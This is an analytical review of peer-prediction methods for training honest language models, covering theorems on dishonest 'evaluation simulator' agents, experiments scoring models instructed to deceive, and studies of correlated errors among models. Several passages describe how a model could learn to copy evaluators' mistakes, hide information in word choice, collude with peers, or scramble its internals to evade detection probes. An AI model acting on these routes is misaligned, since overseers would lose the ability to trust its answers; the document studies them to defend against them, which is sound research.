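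Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict would differ from its best guess about the truth. An engineer who occasionally presses the wrong key makes only noisy mistakes, because the correct label is still the best guess about her verdict. But if she always overlooks one type of fault, a model can learn to predict that mistake. The proof uses the reward, which is 1 for matching the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise. The answer with the highest expected reward is therefore the evaluator's most likely verdict, and a robustly capable agent gives that answer.

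Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a reward for the truth with a reward for matching the evaluator. The same policies are optimal under both rewards throughout training. The theorem then follows from a more general lemma that such a strategy may produce an agent with any goal that training cannot distinguish from the intended one.

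### When the judges are peers

Friedl and colleagues do not apply their theorems to peer prediction, and their proofs assume a reward for matching the evaluator's answer. The argument below extends their reasoning to the peer-prediction score and is not their result.

The evaluator is now the pool of peers together with the expert. Qiu and colleagues score an answer *a* against a target's answer *t* as ln P(t | a) − ln P(t), where the expert supplies both probabilities. Suppose the model being trained thinks the target will give answer *t* with probability q(t). Its expected score for answering *a* is then

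Σ q(t) ln P(t | a) − Σ q(t) ln P(t),

where each sum runs over the target's possible answers. The second sum is the same whatever the model answers. The first is largest when the answer brings the expert's forecast as close as possible to the model's own forecast of the target, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The truth appears nowhere in this formula. It matters only if it affects what the peers say.

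In the earlier yes/no question, the expert assumes that each participant is independently right 80% of the time. Agreeing with the target scores 0.307 and disagreeing scores −0.446. Suppose the correct answer is "no", the model can identify it, and each peer says "no" except for a random slip one time in five. The expected score is then 0.157 for "no" and −0.296 for "yes". The slips reduce the expected score for the honest answer, but it is still higher than the score for the false one.

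Now suppose the question contains a trap, and the model can tell that each peer has a 90% chance of saying "yes". It expects a score of −0.371 for the correct answer and 0.232 for the wrong one. We can call this a distinguishing question, meaning one where the true answer differs from the answer the peers would give.

A model trained with these scores could learn at least three goals: to report what it believes, to predict what its peers will say and repeat it, or to write whatever makes the peers' text easier for the expert to predict. The third is closest to what the score measures.

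The last two goals often lead to the same answer, but not always. Suppose a model in the product-review example expects 60% of its peers to report a good experience. It answers "good" if its goal is to give a peer's most likely answer, but "bad" if its goal is to help the expert, because "bad" brings the expert's forecast closer to 60%.

The table assumes that the model's own belief is correct in every case.

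| What the model has learned to do | The peers are right | The peers share a learnable error | Only the model knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report its belief | Gives the true answer and scores well | Gives the true answer and scores badly | Gives the true answer and earns nothing extra for it |
| Say what its peers will say | Gives the true answer and scores well | Gives the wrong answer and scores well | Gives the peers' likeliest guess |
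| Make its peers' text easier to predict | Gives the true answer, plus anything else the peers are likely to write | Describes the error, with or without the true answer | Describes the peers' likely guesses, with or without the true answer |

When only the model knows the answer, the score may give it no incentive to be either honest or dishonest. If the peers are guessing, and are equally likely to say "yes" or "no", the model's expected score is −0.069 whichever answer it gives. If the peers all have the same mistaken hunch, this is a case of shared error.

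As in the earlier example of peers copying a web page, a free-form answer could give both the truth and the peers' mistake, but the score would not reward the model for including the truth.

Longer answers also create more ways to earn reward without being right. Suppose a peer's written reasoning contains 400 tokens, and reading the model's answer leads the expert to raise the probability of each token by 1%. The model earns 400 × ln 1.01, or about 4 nats. Helping the expert predict a yes/no verdict with even odds can earn at most 0.693 nats. The model could therefore gain more by anticipating its peers' examples and phrasing than by getting the verdict right. Sometimes the best way to anticipate their reasoning will be to reason correctly. The expert's first forecast will also reflect any habits it has learned from the target's earlier answers, so repeating those would earn little. Even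 so, most of the reward could come from text unrelated to whether the verdict is true.

Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's ELK prize contest similarly suggested training a reporter to be useful to a second AI system, for example by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. In *ELK prize results*, the organisers objected that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. It could also give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check, using a code that the second system had learned to read.

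Peer prediction is less vulnerable to this while the expert's parameters stay fixed, because the expert can't then be trained to read a new code. The risk would return if developers trained the expert along with the participants. Limiting answers to a few options would also help, but the method could then no longer score written reasoning, which is one of its main attractions.

### A wrong reward or a wrong generalisation

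If the trap question appears in training, the wrong answer earns 0.603 nats more than the right one, so a model that gives the wrong answer has learned what it was rewarded for. This is reward misspecification, and it corresponds to Theorem 5.1. The theorem also assumes that the model's answer affects nothing that in turn affects the reward. Strictly, the expert's second forecast breaks this assumption because it responds to the answer, but the assumption holds if we treat a fixed expert as part of the reward formula.

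The size of the incentive depends on how common such questions are. If 1% of the training questions are like the trap question, and the peers are right on the rest, a model that predicts the peers scores only about 0.006 nats more per question than an honest one. Training might never pick up such a small advantage if the peers' errors follow a complicated pattern, but it would be easier to pick up if the errors had a simple common source, such as popular misconceptions.

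A more capable model may also be better at detecting patterns in its peers' errors. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites experiments in which smaller language models commonly ignored false labels in their prompts, while larger ones detected that the labels were consistently wrong and produced more falsehoods. These experiments are only suggestive, because they used examples in a prompt rather than a training reward. The paper also proposes a rule of thumb that a model is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. When the peers make learnable errors, predicting their answers is more consistently correlated with reward than telling the truth.

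Developers could try to avoid the problem by training only on questions that the peers reliably answer correctly. For short answers, honesty and peer prediction would then earn the same reward throughout training. A model that had learned to predict its peers would look honest until it was asked a harder question. It would then give the answer its peers would give, even if it knew that answer was wrong and no peers were involved. This is goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, and corresponds to Theorem 5.2. Restricting the questions in this way avoids rewarding the model for copying its peers' mistakes, but also removes the evidence that would show which goal it had learned.

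One could object that this is still reward misspecification, because the developers rewarded the model for predicting its peers and it does exactly that on new questions. In their proof, Friedl and colleagues avoid this objection by treating truth as the training objective and matching the evaluator as the rival goal. The label matters less than whether developers could detect the problem. Checking a sample of rewards against trusted answers could reveal it if the peers make mistakes in training, but every reward would pass the check if they make none.

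Developers could also include distinguishing questions with trusted answers and reward those answers directly. A model that copied its peers would do badly on these questions. But as with the trusted vault operator, a model could learn to predict whoever supplied the trusted answers, and it would then repeat that person's mistakes on questions too hard for them.

### Would training favour honesty?

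Theorem 5.2 shows only that training may produce an evaluation simulator, not that this is likely. The lemma behind it applies equally to absurd goals. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". This reporter would have scored perfectly on any training data from before 2022. They set such cases aside because they expect ordinary regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions, to prevent them.

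The theorem therefore gives no more reason to expect a peer predictor than a banana reporter. A peer predictor is still a concern because it follows the process that generates the rewards, rather than adding something arbitrary to the correct rule. The theorem proves only that this goal is possible, so anyone who dismisses the risk or considers it likely needs evidence of how often training produces it.

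The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either of them. With this definition, the theorem is close to the claim that developers who can't rule out an evaluation simulator may get one. Real training starts from particular parameters and changes them gradually, so it may strongly favour one agent over another that behaves identically in training.

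The paper's abstract is stronger than the theorem. According to the abstract, which doesn't mention indifference, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can produce honesty with certainty. But such a strategy might still tend reliably towards honesty because of where it starts. This objection succeeds only if such a tendency exists and also holds on questions that the peers cannot answer.

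#### Starting from a language model

Pretraining is the most promising source of such a tendency. Developers would apply peer scores to a model that has already learned a great deal about the world and has usually been trained to answer questions. If the model starts out honest, and honest answers earn the highest possible reward on every training question, nothing pushes it towards a different goal. Theorem 5.2 allows for other agents that would score equally well, but gives no reason why training would turn the honest agent into one of them.

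There is some evidence that models can learn a general form of the intended goal. Ngo and colleagues point out that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. A model might similarly learn a general tendency to answer truthfully. Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible that honesty would generalise, because the predictor already represents what is happening, and translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

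This argument works only if the model is honest on hard questions as well as easy ones. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an advanced language model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The author suspects that the same model would call this a superstition if asked directly if it was true, though he hadn't tried it. If so, the model has learned both the truth and what people commonly say, and pretraining alone doesn't determine which one it will give.

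The peers must also make either no errors or only random ones, or the reward will push even an honest model towards dishonesty. And honest answers must earn the maximum score, which is plausible for multiple-choice questions but less so for free-form answers. There, an honest and correct model could still raise its score by adding whatever else its peers are likely to write. Training would therefore keep changing the model even if every peer was right about everything, and it is hard to say whether it would stay honest.

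A model could also learn a mixture of goals, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge. It might report its own belief when it is confident and defer to its peers when it is not. Tests on questions where it is confident would then make it look more honest than it is.

#### Is honesty simpler?

Another argument is that reporting one's own belief is simpler than predicting somebody else's. In the vault example, the human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a mapping between a few human concepts and the predictor's own. A penalty on complexity would then favour the translator. A penalty on computing time might also favour it, because the translator can reuse the predictor's earlier work.

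Christiano and colleagues reply that translation gets harder as the predictor grows. A very large predictor might represent the world in terms far removed from human concepts, while the human model stays the same size. At some point, simulating the human becomes simpler than translating. They are more hopeful about penalising computing time, and leave open whether a clever choice of training questions could make that penalty work. Ngo and colleagues argue more generally that a preference for simple goals need not favour desirable ones.

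If a model has to predict its peers instead of people, predicting them could be easier or harder than reporting its own belief. The model might already work out its peers' answer on the way to its own. In the rolling-circle puzzle, dividing one circumference by the other gives the peers' answer, 3, and the model needs a further step to reach the correct answer, 4. A penalty on computing time could favour stopping at 3. But a rule such as "answer the question correctly" doesn't require the model to represent its peers, and a varied pool of peers is harder to predict than copies of one model. The simplicity argument holds only if reporting its own belief is easier for a model than predicting its peers' answers, and stays easier as the model comes to know much more than they do.

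#### Checking answers against each other

Having several models might help in a different way. Christiano and colleagues mention a result from complexity theory about provers, which try to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. If two provers can't communicate and neither knows what the verifier asked the other, it is much harder for them to keep a false story consistent. Honesty is then the best policy for a much broader class of problems than with a single prover.

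Unlike that arrangement, peer prediction gives every participant the same question, so participants with the same misconception can give the same wrong answer without communicating. Developers would need to ask related questions whose answers could expose the mistake. For example, they could ask one model how many turns the small circle makes and another how far its centre travels. The centre travels 8π, or four times the small circle's circumference, which contradicts an answer of 3 turns.

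This would help only if developers could find such questions for problems they can't solve themselves. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that, for any set of consistency checks, some dishonest strategy will pass them all. They do not consider their argument conclusive, and think an honest strategy might be able to pass some check with much less computation than any dishonest strategy would need.

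### Reading beliefs inside the model

Theorem 5.2 assumes that training cannot distinguish an honest agent from an evaluation simulator that behaves the same way. Methods that examine the model's internal calculations might be able to, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using them to provide feedback. Christiano and colleagues think that some information beyond behaviour is probably necessary.

Researchers need to find the model's belief, not something that resembles it. Suppose they train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to identify true answers. If they train it only on questions that the peers answer correctly, it could learn to detect what the peers would say instead of what the model believes. The probe would then have the same weakness as peer-prediction scores, and to expose it in either, researchers would need questions that distinguish the peers' answers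 from the model's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted theory of what it means for an AI system to believe something.

The method must also keep working if developers use it in training. Several contest entries proposed detecting human simulators by checking whether a reporter's internal calculations help predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center replied that training could produce a simulator whose calculations were too scrambled for the check to work. If simulating people is much simpler than honest translation, even a scrambled simulator could be simpler than an honest reporter. Developers can avoid rewarding this concealment if they use the method only to test finished models and don't keep retraining until one passes.

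## Scoring existing models without training them

Developers can calculate peer-prediction scores for models that weren't trained to maximise them, then use trusted answers to check whether the highest scores go to responses they would want to reinforce. This doesn't test the incentives in the theorems, because the models have never received the reward. Qiu and colleagues ran a series of these tests on 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, law, medicine and general knowledge. They rewrote multiple-choice questions to require free-form answers, and used the answer keys only to check the results.

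### From two prompts to a score

The expert receives a prompt about two students, Alice (the source) and Bob (the target), who answer questions without seeing each other's work. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, followed by a new question with Alice's answer and a space for Bob's. The researchers insert Bob's actual answer in that space and record the probability that the expert assigns to each token. They then repeat this with a prompt that leaves Alice out.

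Suppose Bob's answer is three tokens long. Without Alice's answer in the prompt, the expert gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.01. With it, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.04. Alice's score is ln(0.04/0.01) = 1.39.

The answers in the experiments were much longer, so their scores add up small changes over hundreds of tokens. Qiu and colleagues report lengths of 300 to 1,000 words, but the upper end looks too high because they also set a limit of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words.

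One of the two prompts includes Alice's three earlier answers as well as her answer to the new question, while the other includes none of her answers. If the earlier answers help the expert imitate Bob, Alice gets the credit. Including them in both prompts would have isolated the effect of her new answer.

The published pseudocode also pairs each participant with itself, although the proofs exclude this. If the code also includes these self-pairings, they would give the highest scores to answers that are hard to predict but easy to copy, which favours long and unusual text.

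### Detecting models that were told to lie

In the main tests, every participant in a pool was a copy of the same model, with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. Some participants were told to be detailed and informative, and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. A language model then edited out any caveats that would have revealed the deception. The tests measured how well a participant's score predicted which instructions it had received.

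The experiments compared peer prediction with a simpler method, in which a judge model rates each answer from 1 to 10. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap between expert and participants widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger. When the gap was large, an expert with 135 million parameters did better than a judge with 7 billion. Larger pools of participants also improved detection, and combining several experts usually beat using the best single one.

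A weaker expert is better at detecting lies, which seems odd. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who hears from an informant and must then predict what a defendant will say. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant makes little difference. A weak juror depends on the informant, so an honest one helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of harm. This widens the gap between the honest and dishonest informants' scores.

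This explanation is plausible if the defendant is honest. If he is lying, a dishonest informant may be a better guide to what he will say. The explanation also requires a juror who can follow the testimony, so it can't hold for arbitrarily small experts.

Another of their tests makes the pattern less clear. It shows that a small expert can do well, but that size alone is a poor guide to which experts will. The test scored an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. Averaged over six participant models, this happened 70% of the time with a 360-million-parameter expert and 73% with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The highest average was 74%, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert, but the average with Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter expert, was only 62%. The lowest was 58%, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert. The highest single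 result was 81%, when the Qwen 7B expert scored a model about a fifth of its size.

Telling a model to lie is an artificial way to produce deception, so the researchers also tested MisleadLM, the question-answering model from Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiments. They used Llama 2 7B, the model MisleadLM was made from, as the honest counterpart. Weak experts again did well, which is better evidence than another test with prompts. However, RLHF had also made MisleadLM more persuasive, so an expert could have told the two models apart by style without detecting which answers were true.

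### Scores and correct answers

An honest but mistaken model counts as a success in the tests above, but for training, developers also need to know whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. Qiu and colleagues measured this with four participating models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct. A value of 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative value means higher-scoring answers were correct less often.

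| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360 million | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert did slightly better than a judge six times as large, which is useful for anyone who has only weak models. But developers with a 7-billion-parameter model would do better to ask it directly whether an answer is good. If they used it as a peer-prediction expert and trained on the highest-scoring answers, they would on average favour wrong ones.

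The researchers say these correlations are low partly because correctness has only two values while the score is continuous. This limits the correlation only slightly. If half of the answers are correct and the scores follow a bell curve, a score that separates right from wrong perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.80 with correctness. The limit therefore can't explain a correlation of 0.195 or a negative one.

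Another analysis compared average scores with average accuracy across domains, using models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as participants. Larger models tended to score higher, and the overall correlation between score and accuracy was 0.50. The correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

These averages are easy to over-interpret. The paper reports results for 123 science and technology "domains" and 132 others. The total, 255, is three times 85, so each domain seems to be counted once for each of the three models. A correlation can be high in such data because larger models write more predictable text and are also more accurate, or because some subjects are easier than others. A high correlation for either reason would not show that the score can pick the correct answer to a particular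 question.

The difference between subjects fits the theory. In mathematics, several models can reach the same answer by similar reasoning, so one derivation helps predict another. A historical fact is harder to derive, and if only one participant knows it, reporting it does not raise that participant's score. The researchers suggest that peer prediction resists deception better in scientific subjects because models disagree less about which answers are likely in those subjects. They did not test either explanation.

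### Why honest answers score higher

The results with one honest and one deceptive participant are surprising because the scoring formula gives both participants the same score. Suppose an expert gives the honest answer a probability of 0.4, the deceptive answer 0.2, and the two together 0.1. Seeing the honest answer raises the probability of the deceptive one from 0.2 to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Seeing the deceptive answer raises the probability of the honest one from 0.4 to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Both probabilities rise by a factor of 1.25, so both participants score ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22.

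With only two participants, the scores would always tie if the expert applied probability consistently and used the same background information in every forecast. This is because the score for a pair of answers is ln P(s, t) − ln P(s) − ln P(t), which stays the same if the source and target swap places.

The tie is consistent with Theorem 1, which compares the honest and altered answers of one participant. But it contradicts the intuition that a well-informed source can help to predict a less informed target and not the reverse. It also means that when honest copies won 74% of the two-participant comparisons, the cause was either the mismatch between the two prompts or inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities. Such inconsistencies may reliably favour honesty. For example, a clear and relevant explanation might make any later text on the subject easier for a small model to predict. However,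 this would be a property of particular language models, and the theorems give no reason to expect it to continue under training.

In a pool of two honest and two deceptive participants, the comparisons between an honest answer and a deceptive one add equally to both sides' scores. For a consistent expert, the honest side therefore scores higher only if the two honest answers predict each other better than the two deceptive ones do. This is often likely, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. It is less likely if every liar would choose the same obvious wrong answer.

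#### Length and style

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning dominates the score. An honest answer might score higher because it is true, but also because it is longer, uses more standard vocabulary, or resembles the other answers.

They tried to rule out resemblance as the explanation by using equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, so that honest answers could not win just by being in the majority. They also used a mixed pool of three models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The advantage of weak experts remained, so the main result is unlikely to depend on an honest majority of identical models. However, they ran the mixed pool only twice because they had limited computing power.

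None of these controls matched honest and deceptive answers for length or style. The deceptive participants, across all models, had the same instruction to be extremely convincing, which probably affected their tone as well as their conclusions. A better test would take a correct answer and make only the decisive step and the conclusion wrong, keeping the length and wording otherwise the same. If the score still favoured the correct version, style would be a much less likely explanation.

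#### When most participants are deceptive

The researchers also varied the number of deceptive participants in a pool of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceptive participants scored higher. This roughly matches the yes/no calculations for an expert that assumes honesty.

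The results were better with a 360-million-parameter expert. Honest participants scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. Another test compared each participant's score for an honest answer with its score for a deceptive one, keeping the other three answers fixed. Honest answers scored higher overall in every pool, including those with a deceptive majority.

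The second measure is closer to the theorems, but the pairs for direct preference optimisation depend on the first. Each member of a pool could therefore have an incentive to be honest while the pool still supplies deceptive answers as the preferred training examples.

These are the paper's only experiments relevant to collusion, and they are a limited test of it. The deceptive participants followed the same instruction but could not communicate, and none was trying to raise its score. A group that knew the scoring rule could agree on particular phrases or examples to make its answers predict one another. The experiments do not test how a weak expert would respond to that.

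### Paying for verdicts instead of explanations

Scoring one-word verdicts is one way to avoid the effects of length and style. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) uses one model as a generator, which answers questions, and three others as discriminators, which label each answer "correct" or "incorrect". Each discriminator's reward depends on how its labels relate to the others' over a batch of questions.

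The method divides the batch into two halves. Within each half, for every pair of discriminators, it counts how often both output "correct" (a), only the first does (b), only the second does (c), or neither does (d). It then calculates ad − bc, the determinant of the two-by-two table of counts. A discriminator's score from one peer is the first half's determinant multiplied by the second half's, and its total score is the sum over its peers.

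Suppose a batch has eight questions, and two honest discriminators label the same two answers in each group of four as correct. Each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, so the score is 16. If one of them labels every answer "correct", c and d are both zero, and so is its score. This improves on rewarding agreement, which would reward both for always choosing "correct". But if one discriminator reverses all of its labels while the other stays honest, each determinant is 0 × 0 − 2 × 2 = −4 and the score is still 16, so the method doesn't penalise consistent lying.

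Chen and colleagues state that, apart from such relabelling, honesty maximises a discriminator's expected reward whatever the others do. Qiu and colleagues' peer-prediction score lacks this property, called dominant truthfulness. Chen and colleagues' result depends on the questions in a batch being alike and on each discriminator using the same strategy for all of them.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the discriminators' judgements are independent once the correct answer is fixed, on the grounds that the models run separately. This prevents the models from reading each other's answers, but they may still have learned the same mistakes. Two of the three discriminators are based on Qwen models, and one of those is the same model as the generator whose answers it checks. If all three share a misconception, they can honestly report the same wrong judgement and receive a high score.

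#### What the convergence theorem covers

After calculating the payments, the method adjusts the probability that each discriminator will label an answer "correct" or "incorrect". It uses online mirror descent, which multiplies each label's probability by a factor that is larger for labels that increase the payment, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It adjusts the generator's probabilities in a similar way, to favour answers that match the discriminators' majority label. The language models' parameters do not change.

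According to Theorem 3 of the paper, this process converges to a unique and truthful Nash equilibrium if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. However, the analysis considers only strategies close to a truthful one. Other equilibria exist outside that region. If everyone reverses their labels, nobody can gain by changing back, and if everyone always says "correct", no single discriminator can earn more than zero. The theorem therefore does not show that initially dishonest discriminators would become honest. The proof also needs a stronger condition than the paper assumes on how payments respond to changes in strategy.

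The experiments ran for ten rounds with a learning rate of 0.1. The theorem's guarantee applies in the limit as the rate shrinks, so it can't be used to predict how accurate the labels should be after ten rounds.

#### The accuracy gains

The method was more accurate than every alternative Chen and colleagues tried. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the majority verdict was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.7%. The gains were smaller on the easier ARC questions, from 88.6% to 91.8%, and on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, from 18.1% to 22.5%. Both GPQA scores are below the 25% or so expected from guessing at random among four options.

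The alternatives also combined the discriminators by majority vote, including two quite weak ones. On MMLU, the best discriminator alone was already right 62.7% of the time, and the other two 42.4% and 46.2%. The gain over the best one was therefore 8 percentage points, which is still substantial. All three discriminators ended between 68% and 70%. Their similar final accuracies show that they had moved towards one another and, on these questions, usually towards the truth as well.

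The paper's own examples suggest that some of the gain may come from the discriminators calling more answers "correct". The paper lists their labels for eight ARC-Challenge answers before and after the process. Beforehand, the majority called three answers "incorrect" and five "correct", and three of its eight verdicts were wrong. Afterwards, it called all eight "correct" and was wrong on two. One verdict, about the cause of the cracks in the ice on Jupiter's moon Europa, had gone from right to wrong.

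Labelling every answer "correct" is fairly accurate if the generator is usually right, as it was here, but it doesn't identify which answers to distrust. The determinant is supposed to discourage such uniform labelling. In the final labels for the eight questions, two of the three discriminators labelled every answer "correct", so every pair included at least one of them. If those questions formed a batch, all three discriminators would have earned zero. Eight questions are too few to show how often this happened across the benchmarks. That would require knowing how many of the generator's wrong answers the discriminators still rejected at the end.

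### How often models make the same mistake

Both methods are more useful if the participants make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another collection. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time.

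Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. This matters because developers would presumably want accurate models as peers.

Two models can agree more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met might make the same mistake on the rolling-circle puzzle. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is, then measures how much more often the pair agrees than those estimates predict. The measure is 0 when the pair agrees as often as expected and 1 when agreement is at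 its maximum.

The researchers tested whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. They measured how similarly two models write by compressing their answers to unrelated, open-ended questions, since texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. Agreement on mistakes fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers predicted this agreement much less well. Developers could use the compression measure to choose more varied peers without trusted answers, but even the least similar pairs agreed on their mistakes more than expected.

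Peer prediction can reward models for a shared mistake, whether they make it because they had similar training or because the question is misleading.

#### How many independent opinions?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that choose the better of two responses. Their main group had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

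effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

This number describes how much the average of the judges' errors varies. It means that a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than ten separate opinions would be, but not that three or four judges would be as accurate as ten.

The correlation was much higher, 0.56, among three recent models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They were right about 92% of the time, but counted as only 1.4 independent judges. When one of two judges with that accuracy and correlation is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

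Peer prediction would reward those shared errors. On a question with two equally likely answers and an expert that knows how often the participants agree, an honest participant with 92% accuracy expects to earn 0.28 nats if errors are independent. If errors have a correlation of 0.56, it expects 0.45 nats with the same accuracy. A developer who compared pools of models by their average score would therefore prefer the pool with more shared mistakes.

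Combining strong and weak models reduced the problem. The errors of recent commercial models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open-weight models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six commercial ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three commercial models above reached 93.3% without the small models. Weak models' mistakes differ from those of strong models partly because weak models make many more mistakes. In a peer-prediction pool, weak models also couldn't confirm a correct answer that only the strongest model could find.

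#### When agreement is informative

Agreement between models can be useful even when they share some mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares ways of choosing the best of several answers that one model has written, mostly to mathematics problems. On every benchmark, selecting answers by their agreement with other models worked better than any other practical method. On AIME-24, a mathematics competition, it did as well as choosing a correct answer whenever there was one. Having a model rate its own answers worked much worse. The paper attributes the difference to separate models making less correlated errors.

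*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the opposite with multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them.

The type of question may explain much of this disagreement. A mathematics problem can have thousands of possible wrong answers, so models that make different mistakes will rarely agree. A legal question with a few options may include a wrong one written to be tempting. Peer scores might therefore be more trustworthy in mathematics than in law, which would fit the differences between subjects that Qiu and colleagues found. But wrong answers would still agree on a mathematics problem that invites a particular mistake, such as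 the rolling circle problem.

### What it means for models to be independent

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda, includes the open problem of how to define independence precisely when a safety method relies on several models. AISI also warns that AI systems might be better than people at making binding commitments to one another, for example by revealing parts of their code or reasoning. They might also coordinate without communicating, and in ways people would not expect.

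Researchers have used "independent" for several conditions. Chen and colleagues use it to mean that models judge an answer separately and that their errors are unrelated once the truth is known. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee either condition. Tests by Hossain and colleagues show that separate judges from different companies can have strongly correlated errors, and models with unrelated errors today might still learn to coordinate if they were trained on a common reward.

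Peer prediction also can't use participants whose answers are completely independent, since honest scores would then average zero. The answers need to be related because they are true, not because the models share a mistake or a way of writing. An expert that sees only the answers can't reliably tell which is the reason. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors before relying on agreement. This check could help developers choose the participants for a training run, but training may make the models' mistakes more alike, so developers would need to repeat the check during the run.

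## Training on peer-prediction scores

Measurements on existing models can't show what happens when developers train a model on peer-prediction scores. Four sets of experiments come closer to showing this. Each uses different peers: copies of one model, three different models answering in turn, 64 answers from the same model to the same question, and the labels one model gives to many different questions.

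### Restoring truthfulness after training a model to lie

Qiu and colleagues first lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers written by a model. They then tried to recover the lost accuracy with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 120,000 pairs of answers.

Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered the questions. An expert model with 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one in each preference pair. The researchers split their questions in half for cross-validation.

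This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Ranking the answers by peer prediction worked better than ranking them with a judge model, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Training on peer prediction also raised the models' peer-prediction scores when a different expert, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored them. A very small model can therefore supply a useful training signal for a much larger one.

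But the task was easier than it sounds, because three of the four participants were trying to answer correctly and only one was trying to deceive. If the score only put the deceptive answer last, every pair would consist of a preferred honest answer and a rejected deceptive one. DPO could then undo the deception even if the score never identified the better of two honest answers. A random ranking would make the deceptive answer the preferred one in a quarter of the pairs and the rejected one in another quarter, so its effects would roughly cancel. The score therefore only had to put the deceptive answer last more than a quarter of the time.

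The deceptive model had also probably kept much of its knowledge, because fine-tuning can change what a model reports without erasing what it has learned. Getting a model to give correct answers again is easier than getting correct answers it would never have given before.

Ordinary models are a better test of that harder task. When Qiu and colleagues applied peer-prediction training to models that they hadn't made deceptive, it had little effect. They suggest this is a good sign for evaluation, because the score may work on ordinary models without special training. It could also mean that the score is a poor guide to which of several honest answers is correct, which would fit its weak correlation with correctness in their other tests. Either way, the experiment shows that the training can repair a model that was made deceptive, but not that it can improve on the original model.

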